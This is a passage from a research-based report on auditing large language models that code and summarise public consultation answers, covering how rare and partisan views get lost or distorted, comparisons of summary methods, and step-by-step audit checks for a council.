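| People who thought their view was uncommon | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose answers were unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen people | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The team repeated the automatic test on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each. The average gap was 0.036 for unusual answers and 0.001 for random ones. The gap for unusual answers ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so switching to a better model would barely have helped.

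One point on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the largest gap on tariffs is about 0.6 of a rating point, and the average gap over ten questions is about 0.3. These gaps are modest, but the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on the same criterion. An average can also hide serious omissions. If people whose views are in the summary score 0.6 and people whose views are missing score 0.2, a gap of 0.08 could mean that the summary left out the views of one in five members of the minority.

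Few people both thought they were in a minority and wrote something unusual. Of the people in at least one of these groups, only 9% on tariffs and 10% on AI were in both. On tariffs, the published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 if the two were unrelated. Thinking that you are in a minority evidently has little to do with writing something unusual.

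One person who felt in the minority on tariffs wrote that more data was needed, as many others had. Among the automatically flagged answers, one argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, which is a real and rare reason. Another described using AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary of how AI has changed people's lives can fairly leave out kombucha, but the average gap counts that omission the same as leaving out the ten residents worried about isolation, whose reason could change the council's decision.

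### How far to trust the judge

Every gap in the table is a difference between ratings predicted by DeliberationJudge. Its scores correlate at about 0.48 with the ratings people gave, and at 0.47 to 0.50 for representativeness, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in how well people felt a summary reflected their views. General-purpose models did worse as judges. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average correlation of about 0.20. DeliberationJudge's correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, so a council couldn't simply run it on answers about a barracks and rely on the scores.

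As with coding, random errors in the scores mostly cancel out over 1,000 people, but errors that depend on the kind of answer don't. The judge may give low scores to any answer with unusual content or a hesitant tone, whatever the summary contains, because it was trained on few such answers. Comparison with the random groups can't rule this out because those groups consist mostly of ordinary answers. It shows only that the gap doesn't come from comparing a small group with a large one.

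The ratings are also a concern because the 4,500 people who gave them were not the people whose opinions the models had summarized. Suppose a model perfectly summarizes 50 opinions, none of which mentions race. A rater who thinks tariffs are good for conversations about race will rightly feel that the summary doesn't reflect their perspective, although the model made no mistake. A judge trained on such ratings could learn to give unusual opinions low scores, which would produce a minority gap even for perfect summaries. A more direct test would have people with unusual views rate summaries of sets of opinions that include their own.

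Even with a perfect judge, a gap would not prove that the summaries were unfair. A strictly proportional summary of the answers about the barracks would give 70% of its text to the supporters' view and 10% to the view of residents worried about isolation. If both groups rated how well the summary reflected their perspective, the supporters would probably give higher ratings. To show that minorities got less than their share, the team would have needed to measure the gap for summaries known to be proportional, or at least for some written by careful people, but it compared the models only with one another.

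These summaries therefore probably reflect the opinions of people with uncommon views less fully than those of other people. It is an open question whether uncommon views also get less space than the number of people who hold them would justify.

Older automatic measures are even less suitable for this job. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with a reference text, and BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words. Cunningham and colleagues tried both on an invented debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo would rather have pastries:

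| | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Accurate summary in different words | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Both standard measures score an accurate paraphrase lower than a summary that reverses two people's opinions or leaves one person out. A council that chose a summarizing tool by either measure would favour copying residents' words over reporting their views accurately.

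The last column shows scores from the researchers' own method. A second model extracts what each speaker apparently said from the summary alone, and BERTScore compares this with the original speech. The method scores the paraphrase slightly above both faulty summaries. Three people checked the second model's extractions for 30 speakers and judged them accurate 96% of the time. But the method only works on summaries that name their speakers. A summary of residents' answers names nobody, so a checker can tell whether it includes a view but not whose answer the view came from.

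### Balance between left and right

A summary can lose minority views without showing political favouritism, and vice versa. In the European debates, Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries represented left-of-centre parties more accurately than others, after allowing for speaking order. The difference came mainly from leaving speakers out rather than misquoting them. The two smallest models left out so many speakers that the researchers couldn't detect any difference between parties.

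An earlier study found a left-leaning pattern in tweets. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, tested nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all of them small models that predate ChatGPT. Each summary covered 20 political tweets, in one of three mixes of left and right. A classifier then labelled every sentence of the summary as left-leaning or right-leaning. A fair summary, by the researchers' definition, has the same mix as the tweets. Their published scores translate into these shares for the models before any further training:

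| Right-leaning share of the tweets | Right-leaning share of the summaries |
|---|---|
| 25% | 21% to 37% |
| 50% | 36% to 50% |
| 75% | 40% to 55% |

When three quarters of the tweets leaned right, the summaries were roughly even or leaned left, so here the majority view lost space. The classifier was 92% accurate on tweets. If its errors were equally likely on left- and right-leaning tweets, they would have turned a true share of 75% into 71%, which is too small a drop to explain a share of 55%. Its errors could have been more lopsided on model-written sentences. Huang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and bias, but the largest of these models is tiny by today's standards, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

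The same lead researcher returned to the question with larger models. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, built a dataset called FairNews from 742 US news articles about 181 events, each covered by left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarized the articles about each event. Two of the five measures correspond to the two standards of fairness. One is the gap between the shares of the most and least represented sides, which is zero under equal representation. The other is the distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the articles, which is zero under proportional representation. Lower numbers are therefore fairer in both columns:

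| | Gap between sides | Distance from the articles' mix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models offer the best balance, but their results support only the weaker claim that larger models were not reliably fairer. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B were each the fairest model in their family by the first measure and the least fair by the second, so choosing a model for its fairness depends on which kind of fairness is wanted.

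The team also tested the models on events with equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. Centrist content should have made up a third of each summary, but its share was only 4% to 22%. Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content, the opposite of what researchers found for the tweets and the European debates. Newer models may behave differently, or models may summarize news articles differently. But the labels in FairNews describe whole outlets rather than single articles, and another automatic classifier judged the summaries. If that classifier rarely chose "centre", that alone would make centrist content look scarce.

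News articles are also very different from survey answers. FairNews has about four articles per event, all by professional writers who report many of the same facts, so a summary can easily draw on each one. A council may have thousands of answers of a sentence or two, and most can't appear individually. The share of articles from left-wing outlets also doesn't measure public opinion, so a summary that doesn't match that share doesn't misrepresent any group of voters. The study is a good reason not to assume that a bigger model will treat residents more fairly, but its results can't be used to estimate how unfairly any model would treat them.

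A summary can also balance the two sides correctly and still leave out reasons that people on either side gave. Suppose a summary of the answers about the barracks gives 70% of its space to support and 30% to the full surgery. This matches the split between supporters and opponents exactly, so the summary would get a perfect score on a check for political balance, even though it never mentions the isolation. The five-sentence summary that does mention the isolation would score lower because it gives supporters only 60% of the space.

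## Summary methods that protect minority views

The view of the ten residents who think the barracks are too isolated can drop out of a summary when the model selects, merges or rewords points. A plain prompt leaves all three steps to the model. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) used a typical one as its baseline, a prompt for "a short text containing the salient information". The model determines what counts as salient, and the council never learns how small a group had to be before the model left it out.

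Researchers have tried to take some of these decisions away from the model in three main ways:

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | All the answers | The model selects, merges and writes in one pass | A paragraph |
| Belief-level aggregation | Each answer's positions on a fixed list of topics | A formula combines the positions, then a model writes | A paragraph |
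| Counting first | All the answers and the names of the sides | The model counts each side, then writes | A paragraph, sometimes with numbers |
| Comment selection | Comments, and who approves of each one | A voting rule picks a few comments | A short list in people's own words |

### Combining positions before writing

Belief-level aggregation, which Aghaebe and colleagues proposed in January 2026, is meant to stop a model from smoothing over disagreement as it writes. They tested it on 914 films with about 94 reviews each:

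1. A model reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about any of seven topics, such as the plot, the script and the pacing.
2. A program goes through every possible overall verdict on the seven topics and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the reviews. The distance from one review is the number of topics on which the verdict and the review disagree. Topics that a review doesn't mention don't count.
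3. A model turns each part of the verdict into a sentence and then merges the sentences into a paragraph.

Suppose the council applies this to the 100 answers about the barracks, with the plan, the surgery and the site as the three topics. A verdict in favour of the plan would contradict 30 residents and one against it would contradict 70, so the program picks "in favour". Everyone who mentions the surgery says it is full, and everyone who mentions the site says it is isolated. The summary might therefore read "Residents support the plan, although the surgery is full and the barracks are isolated." This includes the rare reason but omits the 30 opponents, so their objections look like reservations among supporters.

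Aghaebe and colleagues' formula gives the same result as a majority vote on each topic, because the total distance is a sum over separate topics, although they contrast their method with majority voting. If 15 supporters had praised the site for being well away from the town, they would have outvoted the ten who called it isolated, and the summary would have presented the location as an advantage. Opinion on a topic is labelled mixed only if there is an exact tie. The method can therefore protect a rare reason that nobody disputes, but not the smaller side of a dispute.

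GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10. The baseline was a single prompt containing all the reviews and an instruction to reflect the full range of opinions. A plain prompt would not include that instruction.

| | Coverage of opinions: all at once | Coverage: combined first | Showing disagreement: all at once | Showing disagreement: combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
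| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The two Llama models accounted for nearly all of the gain, because they sometimes failed to write a summary when they got every review at once. For one film, both produced programming instructions instead. GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement, probably because the majority vote had removed it before GPT-5 saw the material. When the researchers read summaries of 50 films themselves, they found that GPT-5, working from the full reviews, separated majority and minority opinions most systematically. A council with a strong model therefore has little reason to use the method in this form.

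Oddly, the combined verdicts scored above 5 for showing disagreement. The grader may have given credit for contrasts between topics, such as good acting and a weak script, even though these don't show that any two critics disagreed.

The resulting paragraph is short and easy to read, but a model must first process every answer separately. Whoever writes the list of topics decides which reasons can appear. The film researchers wrote theirs with help from a program that finds common themes, and a similar program might well miss a theme that only ten residents raise. Within a topic, a group has to make up at least half of those who mention it.

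The council could avoid much of this loss by keeping the counts from the first step, which already show that 70 residents favour the plan and 30 oppose it. The model could then base its summary on those counts instead of on a verdict.

### Counting before writing

The REFER prompt tells the model to work out how many texts are on each side and then write a summary that reflects those frequencies. The idea comes from psychology research, which has found that people often reason better about "10 out of 100" than about an abstract probability. The method is meant to prevent summaries from misstating proportions or using vague words such as "some" and "many".

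Huang and colleagues tested it on 900 sets of 30 political tweets and 900 sets of eight product reviews. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. This table shows how far the political mix of the summaries was from that of the tweets, with 0 for an identical mix:

| | Mostly Democratic tweets: plain prompt | Mostly Democratic: counting first | Mostly Republican tweets: plain prompt | Mostly Republican: counting first |
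|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Counting helped a little, except with the smallest model, but the choice of prompt made a tiny difference compared with the kind of tweets. The large distances for mostly Republican tweets mean that the summaries had far too little Republican content, so here the majority was underrepresented. A classifier judged the politics of each sentence, and its errors may explain part of the gap.

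By the 80% rule described earlier, about two thirds of the tweet summaries under-represented one side, whichever prompt the models got. Two thirds is also the proportion of tweet sets that were split unevenly between the sides. A model that gave both sides equal space regardless of how many tweets each had would produce this result, but so would a measure that can't distinguish the sides. The word "balanced" in the prompt may encourage models to give the sides equal space.

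Smaller models can fail to follow an instruction to count positive and negative reviews. Given eight reviews of one product, Llama 3.1 70B began by reporting four positive and four negative reviews, but the 8B model skipped the count and opened with "Overall, this product has mixed reviews". On evenly split reviews, the counting prompt increased the distance between the 8B model's summaries and the true mix from 0.29 to 0.35. For the larger models, counting was generally more useful when the prompt also included "Let's think step by step" or an instruction to be fair. A version with four cooperating AI agents had mixed results.

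Readers can easily notice a missing count but not a wrong one, and a model that can count eight reviews may not be able to count 5,000 answers in one pass. The fairest summaries came from a prompt that supplied the true counts. Huang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because people who want a summary rarely know those counts. But a council that has already coded its answers has good estimates, which it can correct with a hand-coded sample. Giving the model those estimates is probably the most useful version of the method, and it adds only a few numbers to the text.

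Counting protects a minority view only if that view has its own category. With only two categories, the model would correctly find 70 residents for the plan and 30 against, and could still leave out the isolation of the barracks. The council therefore has to list reasons as well as sides. The protection also depends on how the counts are used. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model with a prompt that tells it to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and let a majority determine which side the "consensus view" takes.

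### Selecting real comments

If a summary consists of residents' own comments, the model can't drop a condition or reverse a reason by rewording them. On platforms such as Remesh, participants write comments and vote on some of each other's. The organizers then need a rule for choosing a few comments to show officials. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several such rules, including some from the theory of committee elections, with comments in place of candidates.

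The basic rule is called justified representation. If a final list of k comments must represent n people, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of the comments. If everyone in a group at least that large approves of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something on the list.

Suppose ten residents vote on four comments and the council has room for two. A group then needs five members.

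| Comment | Residents who approve |
|---|---|
| A: "The barracks are empty, so use them" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B: "Why leave good barracks empty?" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| C: "The surgery is already full" | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| D: "It's miles from the nearest shop" | 9, 10 |

Choosing A and B breaks the rule, because residents 6 to 10 all approve of C and none of them approves of A or B. Choosing A and C satisfies the rule. Choosing A and D also satisfies it, because residents 9 and 10 approve of D and the rule requires only one member of each group to approve of a selected comment. Residents 6, 7 and 8 would then approve of neither selected comment.

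The rule doesn't guarantee balance either. Suppose all ten residents also approve of a fifth comment, "Whatever happens, keep us informed." Selecting it satisfies the rule for everyone, so the other slot can go to any comment, even one that only its author likes. This happens in practice. Hafid and colleagues cite *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), in which one or two comments were typically enough to satisfy the rule for a list of eight, leaving the other six or seven unconstrained.

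A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns about the same number of people to each selected comment. The bland comment could then represent only five residents, and the rule would protect the other five separately. It still doesn't guarantee variety. If all ten residents approved of both A and B, which make the same point, the council could satisfy either rule by selecting those two. Hafid and colleagues therefore added a preference for comments with different supporters, as long as the list stays balanced.

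They tested the rules on Americans' comments about protests, with 105 to 307 participants per question. On the two most divisive questions, five randomly chosen comments left more than 20% of participants without one they approved of. Choosing the most popular comments did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, because popular comments often appealed to the same people. The rules based on justified representation left fewer people out, and the version with added variety usually did best for lists of two or three comments. On longer lists, maximizing variety alone could do better than either the basic rule or the version with added variety.

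These results depend on votes that a program mostly filled in, since each participant had voted on only a few comments. The pattern also held in a British dataset with complete votes, but each group there had only five people. Ordinary survey answers come without votes, so the council would have to ask residents to vote or have a model predict which comments they would approve of. Asking a model to choose the comments directly is unreliable, since GPT-4.1 mini sometimes returned fewer than the researchers requested.

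A list of comments is also harder to read than a paragraph, and it doesn't show how common each view is unless the council prints the votes. The longer the list, the smaller a group can be and still be guaranteed a place. With 100 residents and a list of five comments, a group needs 20 members, so the residents worried about the surgery qualify if they all approve of the same comment. The ten residents worried about isolation would need a list of ten comments.

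*Generative Social Choice* (2023) replaces residents' exact words with statements that more people can support. It used a model to turn the opinions of 100 participants into five new statements. In a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit that participants share equally. If 100 residents share 100 words, the ten who worry about isolation are entitled to a ten-word statement, such as "Barracks too far from shops and buses for asylum seekers."

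One system uses GPT-4o to draft statements for groups of like-minded people and predict who would approve of each one. The longer a statement is, the more supporters it needs to enter the summary. Researchers tested the system on comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, then looked for alternative statements that a large enough group would have preferred to those in the summary. They found such a group for 5% of the alternatives, compared with 13% when a single prompt asked GPT-4o for a proportional summary. On three sets of drug reviews, the figures were 10% to 19% for the system and 36% to 65% for the single prompt. GPT-4o also estimated how satisfied each person would be, so the results don't show whether the actual residents would have agreed.

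### How much room should a rare view get?

Giving rare views more space can misrepresent public opinion. Boehmer and colleagues describe nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A summary with one equally long statement for each opinion satisfies justified representation, but they point out that it can be "highly misleading". They would give the majority opinion nine tenths of the space. The danger is considerable on a divided issue, because readers can mistake a fringe position that fills half of a summary for the view of half the public.

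If a summary gives views space strictly in proportion to their support, however, the resident who knows that the barracks flood every winter would get one word out of 100. According to *DOCKET* (2026), US law invites the public to submit "data, views, or arguments" on proposed regulations and requires agencies to answer the significant ones. *DOCKET* also found that no single group of commenters raised every concern. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) warns that declaring a consensus too early can silence disagreement and make a decision less legitimate.

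The ranking of summary methods can depend on whether a test measures how well a summary reflects the share of people holding each view or only whether it mentions every view. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) selects reviews so that their mix of positive and negative opinions matches the whole collection, and a model then writes an answer from them. When AI judges assessed whether the answers reflected how common each view was, this method did eight percentage points better than one that selects reviews for variety. When they assessed only whether the answers mentioned every perspective, the two methods were about equal.

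Stating how many people hold each view resolves much of the dispute. In the earlier one-sentence summary that counts 70, 20 and 10 residents, the view of the ten takes up more than half of the words, but no careful reader would think that most residents hold it. The space given to a view misleads readers mainly when they have no other way to judge how common it is.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue for using AI in public deliberation in *Position*, also want summaries to preserve minority perspectives and match the distribution of opinion. They call this "a non-trivial demand". It is easy with three views, but 1,000 answers might contain 80 different reasons, and a paragraph listing them all with their counts would be unreadable. The counts for rare reasons are also the least reliable, because a few coding errors can double or halve them. People who answer a consultation are not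 a random sample of residents, so the summary should use "10 of the 100 people who replied" rather than "10% of residents".

The council therefore still needs a cutoff, which it can set openly before anyone reads the answers. For example, the main text could give every reason that at least 5% of respondents mentioned, with its count, and an appendix could list the rest. The council would also need an exception for any claim that would change its decision if true, such as the flooding. Officials would have to find those claims by reading the answers, because a frequency threshold can't identify them.

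## How to audit a coding or summarizing system

An audit tests one system (a model version, a prompt and a codebook) on one set of answers before anyone publishes the results. Suppose the council now has 5,000 answers about immigration to the area, half from supporters of party L and half from supporters of party R. It wants to publish the share of each party's supporters who oppose immigration, a list of reasons with counts, and a one-page summary.

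### Fix the figures and the acceptable error

The council should write down which figures it will publish, and how large an error it can accept in each, before it sees any results. It might require the gap in opposition between the parties to be accurate to within 5 percentage points, and the summary to include every reason that at least 3% of respondents give. These decisions determine how many answers people need to read. They also stop the council from running several models and publishing the figure it likes best, or from calling a 10-point error harmless after finding it.

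The choice of measure can decide whether a system passes an audit. In March 2025 the Incubator for AI evaluated Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and treated the ranking of themes as the most important result. On one question, Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277. After reviewers corrected the codes, A had 250 and B had 329. The Incubator presented this question as a success because no theme moved more than one place in the ranking. If A had been "supports" and B "opposes", the corrections would have changed the reported result from more support to more opposition.

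### Have people code without seeing the model's codes

Next, the council draws 200 answers at random from each party's supporters and gives them to three coders whose politics differ. The coders work separately and see neither the model's codes nor the respondents' party. If coders from different sides disagree about an answer, the council can treat it as ambiguous instead of choosing a code by majority vote.

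Hiding the model's codes is important because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion, a habit known as anchoring. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much this could matter. CAT does much the same job as Consult and uses Google's Gemini models. The department tested its coding in two ways:

| | People coded blind | People corrected CAT's codes |
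|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | about 9,100 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different responses, and the department upgraded the tool between them, so anchoring may explain only part of the difference. But precision rose much more than recall, as we would expect if reviewers left unnecessary codes in place because each one looked reasonable. The council could measure anchoring directly by showing the model's codes to half of its coders and hiding them from the rest.

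The result of an audit also depends on the skill of the human coders. Trained online workers had coded eight of the 11 blind questions, and CAT agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with one another. Two of the department's researchers independently coded part of another question and reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while CAT reached only 0.60 against the human codes. That comparison covers just 50 responses, but it suggests CAT did not match careful professionals.

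Coders also need an "other" code, with space to write down what is missing from the codebook. In the Scottish evaluation, reviewers used "other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. Some reviewers said they needed somewhere to put negative responses. On a divided issue, that could mean the codebook has no place for one side's reasons. Most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult later condensed, so the council should read both lists. CAT also missed themes in the blind test, where it found 124 of the 165 that people had identified when it worked without human help.

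### What the tests of Consult show

The Incubator for AI ran a much larger test of Consult on the 2025 disability benefits consultation, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. All of them saw Consult's codes first. Individual reviewers left Consult's codes unchanged 73% of the time, and Consult's F1 score was 0.816. When two people reviewed the same response, their final codes were identical 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. The team concluded that Consult's coding was at least as good as a human process.

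This comparison favours the tool. Each reviewer's final codes differ from Consult's only where that reviewer changed them, but two reviewers' codes can differ wherever either of them made a change. If two reviewers each independently changed 27% of the responses, only 53% would be left unchanged by both. Consult could therefore look closer to the reviewers than they are to each other even if every change they made was justified. The figures for pairs of reviewers also came from an earlier phase, before policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. Two people coding blind would have been a fairer baseline.

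The team separately tested Consult on responses submitted through a campaign. One campaign question was "What impact would losing PIP have on your life" (PIP is a disability benefit), so most respondents probably opposed the reforms. At first, Consult's F1 was only 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.48 between two reviewers. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's F1 rose to 0.86. The evaluation describes these results as encouraging but doesn't explain the jump, so it's hard to know how well Consult would code responses from the next campaign.

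Both government teams checked for uneven errors between groups, but not between political groups. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. The Department for Transport compared CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language, using about 1,200 people's answers to three questions, and found no difference larger than about three percentage points. These results are reassuring about the groups tested, but F1 doesn't distinguish errors in opposite directions. A model might miss support in one group and opposition in another, and have the same F1 for both.

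Many consultations don't ask how people vote, but they often ask whether people agree with a proposal. CAT can already generate separate themes for those who agree and those who disagree, and an audit could compare errors between the same two groups.

### Count errors by party, code and direction

The council can now compare the model's codes with the blind human codes. For every code, it should count the answers that the model missed, the codes it gave them instead, and the answers it wrongly added. Here is what it might find for "opposes":

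| | Party L (200 answers) | Party R (200 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders chose "opposes" | 60 | 120 |
| Model agreed | 54 | 96 |
| Model chose "mixed" instead | 5 | 22 |
| Model chose another code instead | 1 | 2 |
| Model wrongly added | 6 | 4 |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Error in reported opposition | 0 points | −10 points |

The model softens the views of party R's supporters, mostly by coding opposition as "mixed". It would report a gap of 20 percentage points between the parties, when the human codes give 30. The difference in recall is 10 points with a margin of error of about 10, so it could just about be chance. The 10-point error in the gap has a margin of about 6, so chance would not easily explain it, and the true error may exceed the 5 points the council decided to accept. Testing the published figure directly is therefore more informative here than testing recall alone.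 The same hand codes can then be used to correct the figure.

CAT calculates the confidence intervals it reports for each theme by repeatedly resampling its own codes, so they cannot replace this step.

### Swap party names

Party names changed models' codes even when researchers told the models to ignore them, so the council should test whether this happens in its own system. Staff choose 100 answers, including plenty of vague ones, and make three copies of each. One begins "As a party L voter", one begins "As a party R voter", and one has no party name. If the same answer is coded "mixed" with one name and "opposes" with the other, the model is using the name. The council should also run the unnamed copies twice to see how many codes change between identical runs.

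The test doesn't suit answers that criticize a party, and it won't detect a model that infers someone's politics from their wording. For loaded phrases such as "woke council", staff can write neutral versions and have people from both sides confirm that the meaning is the same.

### Try other models and prompts

The council should then repeat the coding with a few other models and reasonable prompts. If the published gap between the parties changes from 20 points to 35, readers need to know that its size depends on the choice of model or prompt.

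McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, measured how much such choices matter for political texts. They ran six open models released between July 2024 and August 2025 on four tasks:

- rating how far speakers at meetings of EU finance ministers approved of a proposal
- judging whether sentences from the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem near or distant
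- deciding whether news about the US economy was positive or negative
- sorting New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight topics

A different model did best on each task. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the lowest average scores but was the best at rating approval. The best and worst models differed by more than 0.15 in average F1, and larger models were not reliably better. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six, tied for the best average, and the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

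Adding examples or changing the prompt had unpredictable effects. These are some of the largest:

| Model and task | Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, climate | Added coded examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | Told the model it was an expert political scientist | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek R1, economic news | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.47 |

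Giving the models an expert role or asking them for reasoning made almost no difference on average across all models. Giving them examples slightly lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that were strongest without examples.

Some of these swings may be noise. Only about 110 of the 1,037 climate sentences mentioned environmental impacts, and the rarest code applied to about 15 of them. The models also ran with settings that allow some randomness. McLaren and colleagues tested no closed models and report no results by party, so the council would have to recount errors by party for each combination it tries.

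McLaren and colleagues recommend first using a few hundred hand-coded texts to choose the model, then testing whether examples help, and experimenting with prompt styles only if the results are still unsatisfactory. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that disagreement between models is also useful at this stage because it points to difficult answers and gaps in the coding rules.

Testing many prompts can make a system look better than it is. Suppose the council tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 200 answers. If their errors were unrelated, the best one would appear to be about 85% accurate by luck. To avoid this, the council can choose the system with one part of the hand-coded sample and report its errors on another part that nobody has used. A team that gives the model the human coders' codebook and never adjusts it can skip this split.

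### Find enough people with rare views

Random samples work badly for rare views. If 3% of people hold a view, a random sample of 100 answers will contain about three of theirs, and it will contain none about 5% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

Three answers are far too few to measure recall. If the model finds two of them, its true recall could be almost anything.

Published checks can be even smaller. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. They validated the coding on 50 answers, with an alpha of 0.81. This was reasonable for their purpose, because the codes only described which issues people had in mind, and the main results came from rating scales. But a sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including nobody with a view that 3% of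 people hold, and it is too small to compare errors between parties.

The Department for Transport gives its staff a calculator for working out how many responses to read when they check CAT's list of themes. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, the result is 120, which gives a 95% chance of seeing every theme at least once if each appears in at least 5% of responses. A theme that appears in only 1% of responses would be missing from 30% of such samples.

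CAT has a separate search for rare themes, or "golden insights". According to the evaluation, CAT found 90% of them, but the reviewers started from CAT's own list and read only a sample of the responses in larger consultations. They could easily have overlooked a rare theme that CAT had also missed, so the true figure is probably lower.

Oversampling gets around the shortage by taking more answers from the places where a rare view is likely to be. Suppose the council wants to check the code "family reunion". It divides the 5,000 answers into three groups: those that the model gave the code, those that only a keyword search or another model picked out, and the rest. Staff then read a different share of each group:

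| | Answers | Read | Hold the view | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave the code | 160 | 160 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Only another search found them | 240 | 60 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| The rest | 4,600 | 200 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| All | 5,000 | 420 | 125 | | 140 |

A random sample of 420 would have contained about 12 people with this view instead of 125. But the council can't use the raw counts, because it deliberately oversampled one kind of answer. Based on those counts, 30% of residents would hold the view (125 of 420) and the model's recall would be 96% (120 of 125). To correct for the oversampling, the council has to weight each answer by the number of answers it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number read from that group. With these weights, 2.8% of residents hold the view and recall is 86%.

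Even this recall estimate is uncertain. If staff had found one person with the view among the 200 answers from the last group, that person would have counted as 23, and estimated recall would have dropped to 74%. Finding nobody is also compatible with as many as 68 people in the whole group holding the view, which would put recall at about 58%. The council should report that uncertainty or read more of the last group. If there are only a few hundred answers, reading them all is simpler.

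The model's confidence may not help find missed answers. When the Department for Transport checked the probabilities behind CAT's codes, they were near 100% for every decision tested, including ones that reviewers judged wrong. Keywords and other models are safer ways to choose which answers to check, as long as staff also read some that neither method picked out.

### Audit the summary in both directions

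To check a summary for false claims, the council needs to trace each sentence back to the answers behind it. The system should list the identification numbers of those answers, and a person should read at least ten answers for each claim, or all of them if there are fewer. That person checks whether the answers support the claim and whether the summary has dropped a condition or changed a reason.

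This won't reveal missing opinions, so staff should also check the summary against the original answers. They draw 50 answers at random, identify the main point of each and look for it in the summary. If a point is missing, they check whether it fell below the council's cutoff or the model omitted it.

Next, staff compare every stated frequency with the corrected counts. In its internal guidance, the Department for Transport prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages, but nobody can check such a phrase unless it is defined. The council could define "most" in advance as more than half, "many" as 20% to 50% and "some" as 5% to 20%, and print the counts alongside.

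### Plant opinions and ask contributors

Staff can test for lost minority views more directly by planting opinions in a copy of the data. They write answers in the style of real residents, with some spelling mistakes, and choose reasons that nobody in the data has given. Matched pairs are useful for detecting political bias:

- "Newcomers' children saved our village school from closing."
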